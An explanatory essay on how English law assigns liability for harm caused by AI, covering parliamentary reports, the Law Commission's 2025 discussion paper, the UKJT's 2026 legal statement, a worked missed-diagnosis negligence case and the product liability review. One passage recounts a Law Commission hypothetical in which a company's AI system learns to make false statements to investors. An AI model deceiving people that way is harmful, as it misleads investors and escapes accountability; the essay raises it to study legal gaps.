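The Lords debated the committee's report on 19 November 2018. According to Hansard (2018), the official record of parliamentary debates, Lord Clement-Jones called the Government's response to the 74 recommendations "a mixed scorecard". He praised its support for an ethical approach and criticised the replies on health, education and autonomous weapons. He repeated that the committee wanted existing regulators to regulate AI and had not suggested a new one. His opening speech did not mention liability or the Law Commission, although the Government's replies on both had been among its vaguest.

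Two peers who had not sat on the committee raised the subject of liability. Lord Kakkar, a professor of surgery, asked how the Government would address liability when clinicians relied on AI to treat individual patients. This was one of seven challenges he put to ministers, most of them about NHS data, staff and money.

Lord Reid of Cardowan spoke at greater length about responsibility. He said that a machine, unlike a human being, cannot be legally responsible, so when something goes wrong every company in the chain can easily absolve itself. Most software comes with an explicit disclaimer of fitness for any purpose, and it is virtually impossible to find out who wrote or tested a given piece of code, when, and against what specification. Reid contrasted this with company accounts, for which a finance director and an auditor take professional responsibility. He wanted a similar chain of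 records linking each AI system to a responsible human "parent".

Such records would help with the evidence problem Reed had described, because a claimant could find out who had tested the system and how. They would not settle who should pay if everyone in the chain had done their job properly. Reid also left open the possibility of legal personality. A machine could not be responsible in the way an adult is, but it might one day have the legal status of a corporation or of a child below the age of responsibility. These models are very different, because a company can pay damages out of its own assets, whereas a machine treated like a child would need somebody else to look after it.

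In December 2020 the House of Lords Liaison Committee published a follow-up, *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*, on the Government's progress with the 2018 recommendations. The first main conclusion listed in *Government publishes response to House of Lords Liaison Committee Report*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, is that AI policy and the use of data by national and local government need better coordination. The Liaison Committee also found a clear consensus that ethical AI was the only sustainable way forward, and wanted the Government to move on from deciding what the ethics were. Coordination and ethics might make harm less likely, but they don't determine whom an injured person can sue. The Government replied on 22 February 2021 in *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, saying it took the warning against complacency seriously.

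## How the advice to wait has held up

In 2017 the Society advised waiting to see whether real gaps appeared in the law. Lawyers have since found at least two, one in the law on driverless cars and one in the law on software that injures people, but they disagree about whether there are many more. The Society has changed its position too, though more on compensation for people harmed by AI than on the rules for solicitors who use it.

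### Driverless cars

The Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart published a joint report on automated vehicles in 2022, and Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. According to a policy brief from interface, a European think tank, the Act means that the person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", is not criminally liable for what the car does in self-driving mode. The manufacturer or software developer is instead responsible for offences that result from the way the car drives. The 2018 insurers' scheme covers compensation.

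This is the best evidence for the Society's advice. The gap was specific, somebody had the job of studying it, and Parliament acted while operators of driverless taxis were still preparing to offer rides. But by February 2026 the Secretary of State had listed no vehicles under the 2018 Act, according to APIL's *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a consultation response from the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers. Cars in which software controlled the steering and speed under a driver's supervision were already on UK roads, but the Act's strict liability did not apply to them.

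### The Law Commission's discussion paper

The Law Commission published its discussion paper on AI on 31 July 2025, more than seven years after the Lords committee asked it to review liability. It was a general paper that made no proposals, not the review the committee had wanted. The Commission described it as a step towards identifying the areas of law most in need of reform.

The Law Commission found possible gaps in criminal law as well as in compensation, since many offences depend on what the defendant knew. For example, a company might let an AI system handle all its correspondence with investors. The system might learn that false statements bring in more money and start making them, with no employee reading the messages before they go out. Under the Financial Services Act 2012, prosecutors would have to show that the company knew the statements were false or was reckless about whether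 they were true. The company would not have known, and it may not have been reckless if the risk seemed remote when it deployed the system. The system cannot commit an offence because it has no legal personality, so possibly nobody has committed one.

Opaque systems cause a different problem for public bodies. A council must provide accommodation for certain children in need, so it sometimes has to decide whether a young person is still a child. The Commission asked how much deference to give an AI system's estimate of a person's age if nobody could tell how the system had reached it.

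The Commission was more worried than the Society had been about the harm legal uncertainty can do. Unclear law can make insurance hard to get. Without insurance, a project may never start, or it may start and leave the people it harms without help. This counts against the Society's unstated assumption that waiting does little damage, though the Commission gave no figures for how often these problems occur. It also left open who should define the duties of people who use AI: judges case by case, regulators through guidance, or Parliament through comprehensive legislation.

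The paper ended with a "potentially radical" option, giving AI systems legal personality so that people could sue them. This might fill gaps in liability, and a system might learn to behave safely to avoid being sued. Developers might also innovate more if they were protected from claims. The main objection is to this protection, because developers could use the system to avoid liability and leave the victim with only a machine to sue.

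The law can create new kinds of legal person, and has done so for temples in India and a river in New Zealand. For AI, lawmakers would have to decide which systems qualify and whether their owners should have limited liability. They would also need a standard of care for a system that might read scans better than a doctor but do other parts of the job worse. The Commission was not convinced that any existing system was advanced enough to justify legal personhood.

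### The UKJT's answer

After the Law Commission asked where the law might fail, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group of lawyers and judges chaired by the Master of the Rolls, examined how a court would apply the law as it stands. It consulted on a draft legal statement in January and February 2026 and published the final version on 7 July, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers only unintended harm.

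The UKJT started from the position that AI has no legal personality. Mishcon de Reya's *AI & liability* (2026) explains that the draft treated AI as a tool of the people who control it. If the victim has a contract with one of those people, a court will look at that contract first. Otherwise, the main route is negligence. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the UKJT's conclusion that English law could largely deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime. The UKJT's statements are not binding, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* points out that English judges have adopted earlier ones on cryptoassets and smart contracts, so this one is likely to carry weight.

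The statement also answers Christina Blacklaws's 2017 question of whether courts should use vicarious liability for algorithms. An employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly, but Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that nobody can be vicariously liable for the AI itself, because it is not a person.

The UKJT and the Law Commission disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Michael Workman, the lead lawyer on the Commission's paper, was also in the expert group that the UKJT's drafters consulted. The UKJT covered only private law, so its confident conclusions do not cover the company with the dishonest AI system or the council guessing a child's age.

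### A missed diagnosis

Suppose a woman has a chest scan at an NHS hospital. The hospital's AI software marks the scan as clear and a radiologist agrees. A year later, another hospital finds a tumour that was already visible on the first scan.

She could sue the NHS trust that runs the hospital. The trust's duty of care is "non-delegable", meaning that it stays responsible even when it relies on others' work. It therefore cannot escape liability for a software defect by blaming the developer, although it could claim a contribution from the developer afterwards, according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026). NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, has confirmed that its indemnity schemes cover care involving AI, so there will be money to pay her if she wins.

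She could also sue the company that built the scanning software. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the UKJT thought this company might owe her a duty of care, but that the developer of a general-purpose model underneath the software probably would not. The distinction makes sense because a company that sells software for reading scans knows that patients will depend on it, while the model's developer may not know that anyone is using the model in medicine.

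Next she has to prove that somebody was careless. For the radiologist, the test is still the *Bolam* test, which asks whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted in the same way. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) puts the test's survival first among the lessons for clinical negligence. If any competent radiologist would have seen the tumour, the software's result is no excuse. If the tumour was so faint that many good radiologists would have trusted the software, she may lose. The trust's non-delegable duty does not remove this difficulty, because it ordinarily requires the trust to ensure that someone takes reasonable care, not to guarantee a correct diagnosis. The Law Commission also raised the opposite case, in which a doctor might be negligent for wrongly overruling software that is better than doctors at the task.

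The developer could argue that nobody could have predicted this particular error. Karen Yeung worried in 2017 that such an argument would leave victims with nobody to sue. The UKJT thought developers or deployers would very probably be liable for what an AI system did autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable" (quoted by Pinsent Masons). The argument would probably fail here, because missing a tumour is a foreseeable kind of mistake for software that looks for tumours. The patient would still have to show that the developer had been careless.

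Causation is harder to prove. A patient suing a radiologist who should have seen the tumour does not need to know why the software missed it. But if she blames the developer for poor training data, she will need the company's records and an expert to show that better data would have made a difference.

She must also show that earlier treatment would probably have made a difference, a requirement that can defeat claims unrelated to AI too. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake had reduced a man's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords, then the highest court, rejected his claim because he would probably not have been cured even without the mistake. Where several causes combine, courts sometimes accept proof that a breach made a "material contribution" to the harm. This could help a patient whose treatment was delayed by several people's mistakes, but not one who cannot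 show that anybody was careless. The UKJT said more about material contribution, non-delegable duties and contributory negligence in its final version, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

Under strict product liability, she would not have to prove carelessness. But the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers goods and electricity, and a program that the hospital downloads is neither. APIL reports the UKJT's view that the Act will not cover software unless Parliament amends it.

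The law treats software differently when it is built into a physical product. The UKJT gave the example of a fridge that catches fire and burns down a house. The owner has to show that the fridge was defective, but it does not matter whether the fault was in its AI system or in a capacitor. So if the AI had been built into the scanner, the patient might have had a strict liability claim, though she would still have had to show that the scanner was less safe than people are entitled to expect. If the hospital had downloaded the same program, she would have had to prove negligence. It is hard to see why her rights should depend on how the hospital got the software. The UKJT is generally confident in existing law, but this looks like a gap in it.

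### The injury lawyers' objections

APIL, which represents lawyers who act for injured people, welcomed the UKJT's draft but thought it too optimistic about evidence. The UKJT had suggested that courts might approach factual causation differently when evidence was hard to get, while admitting that this "remains to be seen". APIL replied that a law firm taking on such a case would run a very large risk, so the claimant might not find a lawyer. This is a serious problem for the UKJT's approach, which relies on judges to adapt the law as cases come before them. They cannot do so if nobody can afford to bring the cases.

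APIL also objected to the fridge example. It said the manufacturer might blame the maker of the AI chip, which is probably abroad. The owner has the burnt fridge but not the software that ran it, and may also have to prove that an extension cord did not start the fire. The objections about evidence are stronger than the one about blame, because the manufacturer of a finished product cannot ordinarily avoid liability under the 1987 Act by blaming a component. APIL had a stronger point about software updates. The Act sets a final time limit for claims, known as the long-stop, which runs from when the producer supplied the product, and it is unclear whether an update years later restarts it.

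Another worry was that a court might treat the system's newly learned behaviour as an outside event that breaks the chain of causation. The developer would then escape liability because the system had learned, as it was designed to do.

APIL's remaining objection was to the UKJT's suggestion that a radiologist might be negligent for *not* using a highly effective AI system. APIL called this too simple, since a tool becomes part of the required standard only after large studies, clinical guidelines and recommendations from bodies such as the royal colleges. The objection is more persuasive because it favoured doctors, so claimants' lawyers had little to gain from making it. The UKJT's overall position hardly changed between the draft and the final version.

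### The product liability review

The Law Commission is now examining the gap in the 1987 Act. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) cites calls for reform from specialist lawyers, industry, consumer groups and insurers. In the same document the Commission called the Act "no longer fit for purpose", as Wiggin's *Product Liability* notes. It opened a consultation on 8 October 2026, and the Law Commission's *Product liability* page lists its provisional proposals. Several would affect the patient with the missed tumour:

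- "Product" would include software and AI systems, whether the customer downloads them or buys them inside a machine.
- In cases with exceptional evidential difficulties, the court could presume that the product was defective, and the producer would have to prove otherwise.
- The long-stop would start again after a producer substantially modified the product, and would extend to 25 years where harm stays hidden for a long time.

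Under these rules she could sue the software company without proving carelessness, and might not have to explain what had gone wrong inside the program. She would still face the problem in *Gregg v Scott*. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027 and the Commission expects to report in late 2027. Parliament would then have to act, so any change will come at least ten years after the Society's advice.

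Most respondents to the European Commission's 2017 consultation had already pointed to this gap. It was reasonable to wait before writing a general law on AI, but the software question could have been studied then.

In autumn 2026, two parliamentary committees went further than the Law Commission. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), for which Yeung was special adviser, called the law "patchy and confused" and asked for an AI Bill and a new regulator. The committee thought developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often worse placed to spot the risks. For example, an NHS trust could have to compensate a patient for a developer's mistake after signing a contract that limited what it could recover. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails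 for growth* (2026) listed liability and redress among ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI.

The human rights committee's criticism was mainly about discrimination, privacy and whether people can get a remedy in practice, so it does not directly contradict the UKJT.

### The Society's later positions

The Society's commission on algorithms in the justice system, launched in June 2018, reported a year later and called for a national register of the algorithms used in criminal justice. The register was meant to improve accountability, since nobody can challenge a system without knowing that it exists. In its 2023 response to the Government's white paper on AI, the Society supported combining flexible regulation with legislation for high-risk uses. This was some way from its 2017 position that there was "no obvious reason" for more legislation or regulation.

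The Law Society has stayed closer to its original advice on the regulation of solicitors. In January 2026 it said that the existing regulation of legal services was sufficient for AI. The argument is good, even if a professional body might be expected to make it. As the Law Commission pointed out, a lawyer who cites a case invented by an AI system already faces professional discipline, a possible negligence claim and even proceedings for contempt of court. The Society's call for the Solicitors Regulation Authority to act on AI in court documents fits this view, because the Authority already regulates solicitors.

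The Society has moved further on compensation. In March 2026 its chief executive, Ian Jeffery, told the Law Society Gazette that people harmed by AI should find it easier to prove what caused the harm and to establish who must compensate them. He also wanted clearer guidance on how professional standards change when practitioners use AI. This is consistent with the Society's view on regulating solicitors, because a client whose solicitor misuses AI can complain to a regulator and claim against the solicitor's compulsory insurance, while a patient with a claim against a software company may have neither option.

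The UKJT launched its final statement at the Law Society, which welcomed it as providing "much needed clarity" (Hughes-Williams and Brain, 2026, *Legal statement on liability for AI harms*). But the statement gave Jeffery only part of what he had asked for. It gives lawyers a better idea of who might owe a duty to whom, but the patient still has to prove what went wrong. The UKJT, which cannot change the law, concluded that no reform was needed. The Law Commission's proposed presumption of defect would make the patient's case easier to prove, but only Parliament can enact it.
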